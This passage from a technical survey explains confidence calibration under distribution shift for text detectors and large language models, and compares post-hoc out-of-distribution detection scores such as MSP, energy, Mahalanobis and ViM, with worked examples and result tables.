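Fine-tuning a larger language model does not guarantee calibration under shift either. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) tested a method that freezes most of the model and treats the small set of weights added during fine-tuning as uncertain. The models were fine-tuned on one set of multiple-choice questions and tested on other subjects. On computer science, law and health, the method had a lower ECE than a Laplace approximation fitted after training, but on engineering its ECE was higher. Its ECE still ranged from 0.111 to 0.204 across the four subjects.

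The problem is more severe for classifiers that decide whether a person or a language model wrote a text. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tested a fine-tuned RoBERTa on ten kinds of text, each time excluding the tested kind from training. The classifier performed well below its usual level on all ten, yet 99.4% of its 10,000 predictions had a confidence of at least 95%. Sending only predictions below 95% for human review would therefore cover just 0.6% of the texts.

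Classifiers that detect machine-written text also face continual change, as new language models appear and human writing develops. According to *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), detectors trained on text from one language model did poorly on text from others. In a simulation, detectors trained on human writing from 2010 mistook human writing for machine output more and more often over the following decade. Methods that adapt the detector with unlabelled text from the new source did much better.

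Developers cannot detect every shift from unlabelled text, however. Reweighting old examples to match the new texts, for instance, relies on the model's representation of them. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael point out in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) that this representation may omit information in the text, and cannot include unrecorded facts about the people who wrote or labelled it. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of sincere reviews and 50% of sarcastic ones, and its representation does not distinguish the two. If sarcasm rises from 2% to 20% of reviews, accuracy falls from 94% to 86%, but the reweighted estimate stays at 94%. Lin and colleagues derive a worst-case estimate that allows for such omissions. It requires an assumption about how strongly the missing information affects the result, and a developer needs labels from the new domain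 to check that assumption against the classifier's true performance.

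## Do large language models know when a question is beyond them?

A photograph from an eleventh class is clearly out of distribution for an image classifier trained on ten. The term has no fixed meaning for a large language model, which has no list of classes and is trained on much of the web, and outsiders usually cannot check what that text contains. How unfamiliar a question looks is also a poor guide to whether the model can answer it. An unusual-looking question about an obscure village may appear word for word in the training data, while the data may not contain the answer to an ordinary question about a minor politician's birthday.

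Researchers instead define the shift relative to a smaller dataset, usually the one they used to fine-tune the model or to fit a correction to its confidence. They then test the model on questions that differ from that dataset in one or more ways.

| What changes | Fitted on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Mathematics in Romance languages | Mathematics in other languages |
| Subject | Mathematics | Trivia |
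| Difficulty | Easy school science questions | Harder ones |
| Answer format | Open-ended instructions | Multiple choice |

Another approach is to ask the model very hard questions, which requires no reference dataset. All these tests have correct answers, so accuracy and ECE still apply. Confidence here means the estimated probability that the model's answer is correct.

### Four sources of confidence

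A language model produces text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. For a multiple-choice question, a researcher can take the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to sum to one, which turns the model into an ordinary classifier. In *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025) compared the entropy over these letters with the entropy over the whole vocabulary in ten small Llama and Mistral models. They analysed each subject separately, because results can vary widely between them, and found moderate to strong evidence that both entropies are related to correctness.

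For a longer answer of $L$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_L$, the usual score is their geometric mean:

$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{L} p_t\right)^{1/L}.$$

This score measures how predictable the wording is, not whether the answer is right. Suppose a response has 990 routine tokens with a probability of 0.99 each and ten decisive ones with a probability of 0.3 each. The score is 0.98 because the routine tokens far outnumber the decisive ones.

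A second method is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. The percentage can refer to the answer as a whole, however it is worded, but it is just more generated text, and ordinary training does little to tie it to accuracy. A third method is to ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. This takes more computation and, like a deep ensemble, does not detect a mistake that the model makes every time. The fourth is to train a separate predictor of correctness, typically on the model's internal features. This requires answers marked right or wrong, and what the predictor learns from one kind of question may not apply to another.

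Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested all four on nine reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The table averages results over 36 combinations of model and dataset, and the datasets cover mathematics, science and general knowledge. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

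| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, whole response | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Token probabilities, final answer only | 0.296 | 0.622 |
| Stated percentage | 0.268 | 0.635 |
| Agreement with 100 further answers | 0.090 | 0.836 |
| Predictor trained on marked answers | 0.051 | 0.732 |

Agreement was by far the best at separating right answers from wrong ones. The trained predictor had the lowest ECE, as expected, since the marked answers it was trained on came from the same datasets as the test questions. Restricting the token probabilities to the final answer made them worse. The reasoning usually contains the answer by then, so the model is probably copying it, whether it is right or wrong.

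Users often see none of these numbers and have to judge by the wording. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models used a hedge such as "probably" in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging only weakly separated wrong answers from right ones (AUROC 0.56), and 40.2% of unhedged answers were wrong. Some of the questions left out necessary context, such as which person or place they referred to. Only 27 of 471 attempted answers to these questions stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context first.

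### What post-training does to confidence

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues asked models to judge whether their own answers were true. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. These predictions worked well on familiar tasks and partly generalized to new ones, where they were less well calibrated.

In its report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI found that the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice test, but that post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, made the match worse. One common form of post-training rewards answers that people prefer. Another, for reasoning models, uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that a program can verify as correct.

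Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) made a measurement of the second kind in *CALIBER*. They trained a model with 30 billion weights to solve mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers in the required format, and asked it to state its confidence. The table compares the model before and after this training. GPQA contains difficult multiple-choice science questions, and TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain short factual ones.

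| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 75.1% → 83.3% | 0.137 → 0.162 | 0.609 → 0.528 |
| GPQA | 54.0% → 59.9% | 0.248 → 0.400 | 0.626 → 0.503 |
| TriviaQA | 52.6% → 57.4% | 0.298 → 0.418 | 0.597 → 0.509 |
| SimpleQA | 3.6% → 5.1% | 0.887 → 0.942 | 0.583 → 0.506 |

If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus the ECE. After training, this sum is between 99% and 100% on every dataset, including SimpleQA, where 19 out of 20 answers were wrong. The reward didn't depend on the stated confidence, so it didn't favour an honest percentage over a high one.

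### Learning confidence from mathematics

CALIBER adds such an incentive. The model states one confidence before it starts reasoning and another after it has answered. Finlay and colleagues argue that these should estimate different things. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how often it would solve this problem, so they compare the first confidence with the share of correct answers among several attempts. The second refers to one particular answer, so they compare it with whether that answer is correct. If $c_i$ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and $\hat p$ is the share of correct attempts, the reward for attempt $i$ is

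$$c_i + \left[1-(p_{\text{before}}-\hat p)^2\right] + \left[1-(p_{\text{after}}-c_i)^2\right],$$

plus a point for following the required format. The first term is necessary because a model could otherwise earn a high reward by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 and 30 billion weights on 30,000 mathematics problems, then tested them on the other subjects without further training. They compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods that use only one confidence. One of these versions, in which the model states its confidence before answering, shows how misleading a low ECE can be. With it, the larger model had an ECE of 0.023 on mathematics but an AUROC of 0.508. The published figures are consistent with the model stating about 80% confidence on every question. That is close to its 83% accuracy on mathematics but far above its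 5% accuracy on SimpleQA, where its ECE was 0.756.

The next table compares CALIBER's second confidence with a similar constant. The Brier score here is the squared difference between the confidence and $c_i$, which is half the two-class score used earlier. The last column gives $a(1-a)$, the score for always stating the model's true accuracy $a$ on that dataset.

| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE, best earlier method | ECE, CALIBER | Brier, CALIBER | Brier, constant |
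|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 78.0% | 0.059 | 0.028 | 0.130 | 0.172 |
| 7B, GPQA | 38.2% | 0.127 | 0.093 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.121 | 0.082 | 0.173 | 0.233 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.464 | 0.296 | 0.163 | 0.048 |
| 30B, mathematics | 81.7% | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.115 | 0.150 |
| 30B, GPQA | 58.0% | 0.090 | 0.025 | 0.205 | 0.244 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 57.0% | 0.119 | 0.111 | 0.170 | 0.245 |
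| 30B, SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.374 | 0.399 | 0.214 | 0.047 |

On TriviaQA, and for the larger model on GPQA, the confidence was clearly informative. The smaller model's result on GPQA is less impressive than its ECE suggests, because stating 38% every time would have given a slightly better Brier score. On SimpleQA, average confidence was still about 35% for the smaller model and 45% for the larger one, although accuracy was 5%. Comparing the models with a constant confidence is demanding, since nobody can set the constant to the accuracy on a new subject without marking some answers, but it shows how much error remained where accuracy was lowest.

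Matching each confidence to its own target seems to help. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, the smaller model's ECE rose from 0.296 to 0.529 on SimpleQA, and the larger model's rose from 0.025 to 0.143 on GPQA. The smaller model's ECE on mathematics fell slightly, to 0.024, so a developer who tested it only on mathematics would have had little reason to prefer the original version. Finlay and colleagues suggest that the first confidence teaches the model to use signs of difficulty in the question itself, but they have not tested this explanation directly.

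### Learning confidence from agreement

The method of Zollo and colleagues needs no marked answers. It uses agreement as a stand-in for correctness and avoids most of the cost of repeated sampling. For each practice question, the model answers twice, and a program records whether the answers agree. One such result says little about that question, but averages over many questions are informative. Let $S$ be the probability that a second answer would agree with the first, $B$ the observed result (1 for agreement, 0 otherwise) and $U$ any score computed from the first answer. Then

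$$\mathbb{E}[B \mid U] = \mathbb{E}[S \mid U].$$

Suppose 200 practice answers have token probabilities near 0.95, and a second answer to the same question agrees with 140 of them. The method then assigns about 70% confidence to later answers with that score. It sets the confidence for all scores at once by fitting a step function that never decreases. In the main version, the score comes from a small predictor trained on the model's last hidden layer instead of from token probabilities. After deployment, the model answers each question only once.

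Zollo and colleagues tested the method under shift by fitting it on mathematics problems in one group of languages and using it on problems in another. The problems covered eight languages, including English, Russian, Arabic and Indonesian. They also transferred the method between two mathematics datasets and among three question-answering datasets.

| Shift | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, binary agreement | ECE, 100 further answers |
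|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.045 |
| Mathematics dataset | 0.101 | 0.095 | 0.035 |
| Question-answering dataset | 0.290 | 0.157 | 0.141 |

The method reduced the ECE from about 0.14 to 0.08 under a change of language, but barely improved it between mathematics datasets. A simpler version, which only corrects the token probabilities, had a lower average ECE than the main version without a shift (0.069 against 0.083), but its ECE between mathematics datasets was 0.140, worse than with no correction. The first and last columns involve no fitting, so changing the practice questions does not affect them. For binary agreement, that change raised the ECE from 0.046 to 0.095 on mathematics and from 0.119 to 0.157 on question answering.

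Using agreement with 100 further answers as the confidence score still left an ECE of 0.141 on question answering, so better fitting alone would not solve the problem there. If a model names the same wrong person nine times out of ten, a perfect estimate of agreement gives that answer a confidence of 90%. Zollo and colleagues prove that the method's calibration error with respect to agreement shrinks as the number of practice questions grows. The proof does not cover correctness, and it does not apply when the questions shift.

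### Fine-tuning on related questions

A shift can be much smaller than the one from mathematics to trivia. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on school science questions from ARC-Easy and tested it on three related multiple-choice datasets. They noticed that calibration was best early in fine-tuning, and further training raised accuracy only slightly while making the model much more overconfident. Their method saves an early copy of the model and penalises the final model for moving too far from the copy's predictions. A second penalty applies the same constraint to predictions based on how close a question's features are to the typical features of each answer class.

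| Test questions | Accuracy, ordinary | ECE, ordinary | ECE, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (familiar) | 92.8% | 0.065 | 0.017 |
| SciQ | 92.4% | 0.067 | 0.025 |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.8% | 0.183 | 0.093 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.1% | 0.254 | 0.125 |

The ordinary model's accuracy fell by 21 points from ARC-Easy to CommonsenseQA. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell only from about 99% to 97%. The repair roughly halved the expected calibration error (ECE) on the two harder sets, to 9 and 12 points.

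However, most of the ordinary model's calibration error on ARC-Challenge remains without the shift. Another copy of Llama 3, which Xie and colleagues fine-tuned on ARC-Challenge, had an ECE of 0.172 there, almost as high as the 0.183 of the copy fine-tuned on ARC-Easy. The ARC-Challenge questions are harder, and ordinary fine-tuning on either set makes the model nearly certain of its answers. The shift matters more for the repair, which lowered ECE to 0.036 with fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge but only to 0.093 with fine-tuning on ARC-Easy.

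Temperature scaling can fail badly when the answer format changes along with the questions. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four models post-trained with human preferences. In their main test, they fitted the temperature on Alpaca, a set of general questions with free-form answers, and then applied it to multiple-choice exams. For comparison, they also fitted the temperature on the exam questions.

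| Model | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature from Alpaca | ECE, temperature from exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The temperature from Alpaca made two of the four models worse. Several next words are often acceptable in free text, so a temperature that suits free text may not suit a choice between four letters. Jin and colleagues propose fine-tuning the model with an objective that favours less concentrated predictions. This reduced Llama 3.1's ECE to 0.105 and Mistral's to 0.082, although Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%.

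They also tested a shift from one set of open-ended factual questions to another, keeping the format fixed and measuring confidence by agreement among sampled answers. The average calibration error fell only from 0.085 to 0.067, and for OLMo 2 it did not fall at all. They did not report results for temperature scaling in this test, so it is unclear how much of its earlier failure was due to the change of format.

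### Frontier models on very hard questions

The models in these experiments are small. For the strongest ones, the most useful public figures come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be difficult for AI systems. Each model gives an answer and a percentage confidence. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reports accuracy beside a calibration error, which is the root mean square of the gaps between accuracy and confidence:

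$$\sqrt{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}.$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so this number is never lower than the ECE for the same bins. If a model's stated confidence were always 100%, its error would be about one minus its accuracy. The last column of the table gives that value. The figures for named models are from February 2026, as listed in the encyclopaedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The first two rows are from Scale's leaderboard in late November.

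| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, November 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
| Second most accurate, November 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 94 |

When the exam first appeared, models were typically less than 10% accurate and had a calibration error above 80. Much of the improvement since then comes from models answering more questions correctly, which leaves less room for overconfidence. The most accurate model's error is only 6 points below that of a model that is always certain. Its accuracy is similar to the highest results from a separate test, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*, where Claude Fable 5 scored 55.5%.

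A model can also have a lower error without being more accurate. The second most accurate model has an error of 20, far below those of models with similar accuracy. Among less accurate models, one has an accuracy of 20.3% and an error of 34, while another has an accuracy of 21.6% and an error of 72. The difficulty of the questions is the same for every model, so it cannot explain such large differences.

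The exam probably exaggerates how overconfident models are on ordinary hard questions. Its creators accepted a question for review only if several leading models of the time had failed it, or had done no better than chance on multiple choice. If a perfectly calibrated model answered 1,000 questions with 80% confidence, it would get about 200 wrong, and on an exam made up of those 200 it would have 80% confidence and no correct answers. This effect should be weaker for later models, which weren't used to select the questions. Errors in the answer key also make models look overconfident. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

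### Does scoring reward guessing?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models make confident false statements partly because of how people score them. In its account, pretraining produces statistical errors where a model has no way to distinguish facts from falsehoods. Post-training could teach the model to express doubt in those cases, but most tests give no credit for doing so.

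The incentive is easy to calculate. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, guessing gives an expected score of 70 and admitting ignorance gives 60. If a wrong answer also costs one point, guessing gives $60 + 10 - 30 = 40$, and admitting ignorance still gives 60. In general, if a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points, answering pays only when the probability $p$ of being right satisfies

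$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

If a benchmark doesn't penalize wrong answers, guessing raises a model's expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how established benchmarks are scored instead of adding new tests for false statements, because developers could ignore the new tests and keep competing on the old ones.

There is good evidence that benchmarks give models an incentive to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, that mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Scale publishes calibration errors for Humanity's Last Exam but ranks models by accuracy.

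The evidence that this incentive causes overconfidence is less direct. The closest is an experiment by Finlay and colleagues, in which rewarding only correct answers left the 30-billion-weight model stating almost complete confidence in every answer. Adding a reward for accurate confidence largely reversed this on mathematics. But the experiment changed the reward during training, while Kalai and colleagues propose changing public benchmarks and expect developers to respond. It also measured stated percentages, not whether a model declines to answer.

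*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* also points to a possible cause other than benchmarks: training on human preferences, because the people who compare answers often prefer fluent, confident ones. Changing how benchmarks are scored would not remove that preference.

Better incentives would not be enough either if a model cannot identify which questions it is likely to get wrong. CALIBER's reward penalised confident mistakes throughout training, but the training covered only mathematics, and the larger model's confidence on SimpleQA was still about 40 points too high.

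## How do out-of-distribution detectors work, and what do they catch?

A classifier with a fixed list of classes cannot correctly label an input that belongs to none of them, so it needs an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector to flag the input. Most detectors are post-hoc, meaning they use a trained classifier's logits or features without changing its weights.

The baseline detector uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability the network assigns to its top class, and flags inputs for which it is low. This assumes that the network won't assign a high probability to any known class when an input is unfamiliar. The other scores rely on different assumptions. In the formulas below, a higher score is stronger evidence that an input is out-of-distribution, though many papers use the opposite sign.

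### Scores from the logits

The softmax function discards the overall level of the logits. The maximum logit and the energy score keep it:

$$s_{\text{max logit}} = -\max_k z_k, \qquad s_{\text{energy}} = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

The maximum-logit and energy scores both assume that an OOD input activates every known class weakly. They are usually close, because $\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$ lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus $\ln K$. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that energy often separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than MSP.

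One reason is that a long list of classes usually contains some that look alike. Suppose a model is shown a photograph of a terrier and assigns a logit of 10 to each of two terrier breeds and much lower logits to all other classes. Its confidence is only 50%, so MSP may flag the photograph even though the breed was in the training data, but the largest logit is still high.

### Scores from the features

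The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features $\phi$ are from the nearest class average, relative to the normal variation within a class. The developer computes the average features $\mu_c$ of each class in the training data and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for the variation around those averages. The score is

$$s_{\text{Maha}} = \min_c\, (\phi-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi-\mu_c).$$

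The Mahalanobis method models each class as a normal distribution, with the same spread for all classes, and assumes that out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs fall outside all of them. It gives more weight to deviations in directions where training images vary little. A refinement called Mahalanobis++ first rescales every feature vector to length 1. Another variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single distribution fitted to all classes together. According to *SABRE* (2026), this improves the detection of near-OOD inputs.

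A nearest-neighbour detector stores the features of the training images and scores a new input by the distance from its features to the $k$-th closest stored ones. An OOD input should be far from all the stored examples. The method works without assuming any particular shape for the classes, but it needs the stored features whenever it runs.

ViM combines features and logits. It finds the directions in which the training features mostly vary and measures the part of $\phi$ that lies outside them, $\phi^{\perp}$. In the notation of Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, but with the sign reversed, the score is

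$$s_{\text{ViM}} = \alpha\lVert\phi^{\perp}\rVert - \ln\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

The constant $\alpha$ puts the two parts on the same scale by making the average of $\alpha\lVert\phi^{\perp}\rVert$ over the training data equal to the average of each input's largest logit. ViM therefore gives a high score to inputs with unusual features, low logits or both.

### Four X-rays, six scores

Suppose a network separates pneumonia from oedema using three features. The first is the logit for pneumonia, the second is the logit for oedema, and the third affects neither logit. The average features are (4, 0, 0) for pneumonia and (0, 4, 0) for oedema. Within each class, the standard deviation is 1 for each of the first two features and 0.2 for the third, which makes $\alpha$ about 25. The stored training image closest to the knee X-ray has features (3, −1, 0), and the one closest to the other three X-rays has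 features (5, 1, 0).

| X-ray | Features | Confidence | Max logit | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | (5, 1, 0.2) | 98% | −5.0 | −5.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Knee | (1, −3, 0.2) | 98% | −1.0 | −1.0 | 19.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Hand | (5, 1, 1) | 98% | −5.0 | −5.0 | 27.0 | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| Tuberculosis | (5, 1, 0.1) | 98% | −5.0 | −5.0 | 2.3 | 0.1 | −2.5 |

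The logits differ by 4 in every row, so the confidence is the same and MSP cannot separate any of these images. Maximum logit and energy catch the knee, whose logits are low, but not the hand. The feature scores and ViM catch both. Mahalanobis distance is larger for the hand than for the knee, because a third feature of 1 is five standard deviations from normal. Plain nearest-neighbour distance doesn't take standard deviations into account, and it is larger for the knee. All the scores miss the tuberculosis X-ray, and three rate it as more familiar than the pneumonia.

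### Training on outliers

Outlier exposure changes the network itself. During training, the developer mixes in images from outside the known classes and penalises confident predictions on them. For a labelled image $x$ with true class $y$ and an outlier $x'$, the loss is

$$-\ln \pi_y(x) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln \pi_k(x').$$

The first term is the usual loss. The second, scaled by $\lambda$, is lowest when the network gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$ on an outlier. With two classes, a 98% confident prediction on an outlier adds $2.02\lambda$ to the loss, while an even split adds $0.69\lambda$. The earlier calibration study used the same target for its texture photographs, but only to help choose one temperature. In this method the outliers affect every weight in the network, so it can learn to be uncertain about them and stay confident about known classes.

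After training, the developer can use MSP or another score as before. The method assumes that later OOD inputs will resemble the chosen outliers closely enough for the model to be uncertain about them too. A fair test must therefore use different classes for the training outliers and the OOD test images. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) enforce this rule in *OpenOOD v1.5* and report that the previous version of their benchmark broke it, which turned detection into ordinary classification.

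### Comparing images with words

A vision-language model such as CLIP converts images and text into vectors that it can compare. To build a classifier, a user only has to write down the names of the classes. The similarity between an image $x$ and a label $t$ is

$$a(x,t) = e^{\cos(x,t)/\tau},$$

where $\cos(x,t)$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors and $\tau$ is usually 0.01. Dividing each similarity by the total over all class names gives probabilities, and the detector called MCM flags images whose highest probability is low. It is MSP with names in place of trained classes.

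NegLabel adds a list of negative labels, words that do not describe any known class. Its score is the share of the total similarity that falls on them:

$$s_{\text{NegLabel}} = \frac{\sum_m a(x,\hat t_m)}{\sum_c a(x,t_c)+\sum_m a(x,\hat t_m)},$$

where the $t_c$ are the class names and the $\hat t_m$ the negative labels. Suppose the classes are "cat" and "dog", and a photograph of a fox has cosines of 0.22 and 0.25 with them. MCM's highest probability is 95%, for "dog". If "fox" is on the negative list with a cosine of 0.30, it takes 99% of the total and NegLabel flags the image. If the closest negative label is "carburettor", with a cosine of 0.10, the score is practically zero. NegLabel thus assumes that some word on its list fits an OOD image better than any class name.

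Unlike the classifiers above, such a model may have been trained on many images of foxes. Here, "OOD" means only that the image's subject is not on the user's list of names.

### Near and far OOD

OpenOOD, the standard benchmark, compares detectors using shared datasets and code. The original *OpenOOD* (2022) defined near OOD as new classes in a similar style of image, and far OOD as new classes that also look obviously different. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 objects are near OOD, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes are far OOD.

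Zhang and colleagues extended the benchmark to ImageNet and to nearly 40 methods. Because ImageNet has 1,000 varied classes, they found it hard to decide by meaning which images count as near OOD, so they grouped the datasets by how difficult they were for detectors. Near OOD on ImageNet is therefore harder than far OOD partly by definition.

The difference is large even for a strong network. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a heavily pretrained transformer with 91.5% accuracy on relabelled ImageNet images. The table gives the FPR95 of the detector that did best on each dataset. FPR95 is the share of OOD images a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. These figures are optimistic because nobody can pick the best detector in advance.

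| OOD images | Number | Lowest FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 10,000 | 1.2% |
| Varied photographs (OpenImage-O) | 17,632 | 5.8% |
| Textures | 5,640 | 21.2% |
| Similar classes (SSB-hard) | 49,000 | 33.1% |
| Images mislabelled in ImageNet (Fi-ImageNet-1k) | 655 | 65.0% |

In *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) attribute such misses to scores that summarise the whole image. For example, a bucket may differ from the known class "basket" only in the texture of its sides, and the summary can lose that difference.

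### Does any method win throughout?

Zhang and colleagues found that no method was always best, and later tests had the same result. The next table gives AUROCs from *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Score | House numbers | Textures | Scenes (LSUN) | Scenes (Places365) | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
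| MSP | 90.1% | 87.2% | 97.0% | 87.9% | 91.1% |
| Maximum logit | 88.6% | 84.4% | 99.2% | 89.6% | 91.8% |
| Energy | 88.5% | 84.2% | 99.3% | 89.7% | 91.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 97.0% | 96.0% | 90.8% | 82.1% | 90.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 95.0% | 92.3% | 95.3% | 90.5% | 93.7% |

The averages for the first four scores are within about a point of one another, but the scores catch different images. On house numbers, the FPR95 was 16% for Mahalanobis distance and 45% for energy. On the LSUN scenes, it was 56% for Mahalanobis distance and 3% for energy. A developer who doesn't know which kind of images to expect has some reason to prefer nearest-neighbour distance here, since it was never far behind the best score.

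The choice also depends on the network. Several newer methods edit the features before computing a logit score. ReAct caps unusually large features. ASH-S sets the smaller ones to zero and enlarges the rest, while SCALE enlarges them all. Guglielmo and Masana's RAS keeps the order of the features but replaces their values with the average sorted values from the training data. The table gives the AUROCs that Guglielmo and Masana report.

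| Score | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 90.0% | 80.2% | 84.0% | 59.4% | 72.4% |
| ReAct | 89.3% | 80.5% | 87.2% | 80.9% | 79.1% |
| ASH-S | 82.9% | 81.5% | 89.7% | 26.9% | 22.7% |
| SCALE | 85.2% | 81.3% | 90.4% | 65.2% | 68.6% |
| RAS | 90.2% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 84.9% | 81.5% |

SCALE was the best method on ResNet-50 but worse than plain energy on the ViT. ASH-S fell far below 50%, so it usually rated familiar images as more likely to be OOD than actual OOD images. Both methods multiply the features by $e^r$, where $r$ is the sum of all features divided by the sum of the largest. In a ResNet no feature is negative, so $r$ is at least 1. ConvNeXt and ViT have negative features, which can make $r$ small or negative. For features of 4, 3, 1 and 0, with the top two counted as largest,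 the factor is 3.1. For 4, 3, −3 and −5 it is 0.87, which shrinks the features.

How well a detector works depends on how the network was trained, even when the architecture is fixed. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet with different methods. The kind of OOD image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The particular combination of network and detector explained another 21%, far more than either did alone. SCALE had the best average rank, but its results varied widely between networks. Scores based on distances or on statistics of the features were more stable.

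More accurate classifiers were not reliably better at detection either. The average AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, and then fell slightly. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the fall to training methods such as MixUp, which blends pairs of images and makes the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more. Zhang and colleagues had found that altering the training images helped detection, so the effect seems to depend on the type of alteration.

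The same experiments help to explain why Li and colleagues still call MSP highly competitive. MSP separated OOD images from familiar images that the network classified correctly with an AUROC of 90.7%, but this fell to 67.7% for familiar images that the network misclassified. Nearest-neighbour distance scored 89.1% and 84.0% on the same comparisons. MSP was much better at detecting the network's mistakes on familiar images, with an AUROC of 84.8% compared with 63.2%. A user who wants to detect both OOD images and mistakes on familiar ones may therefore want both scores.

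*Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that combining several scores consistently outperforms single methods on CIFAR and ImageNet. This is plausible, since the scores miss different images, but the result comes from the method's developers.

### Label sets and pretraining

All five methods in the table of Guglielmo and Masana's results did better on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. Energy, for example, fell from 90.0% to 80.2%, though ASH-S fell by only 1.4 points. The architecture was the same and the OOD images were nearly the same. More classes cover more of the space of possible features, which makes unfamiliar inputs harder to distinguish. But CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many training images per class, because the two datasets have the same total number.

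Pretraining often improves detection more than changing the score does. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) compares detectors on NINCO, a set of near-OOD photographs. The table shows the percentage of these photographs that each detector accepted, so lower is better. ImageNet-21k is a larger collection with about 21,000 classes.

| Network | Accuracy | MSP | Max logit | Nearest neighbour | ViM | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
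|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT v2, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 85.5% | 57.0 | 63.9 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 50.6 | 45.6 |
| BEiT v2, fine-tuned on ImageNet-21k | 85.1% | 40.8 | 28.7 | 44.3 | 33.0 | 47.5 | 33.9 |
| ViT-L, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 83.6% | 45.9 | 34.0 | 41.5 | 30.9 | 32.2 | 27.2 |
| DINOv2 | 83.0% | 48.3 | 37.2 | 54.7 | 35.2 | 42.4 | 57.7 |

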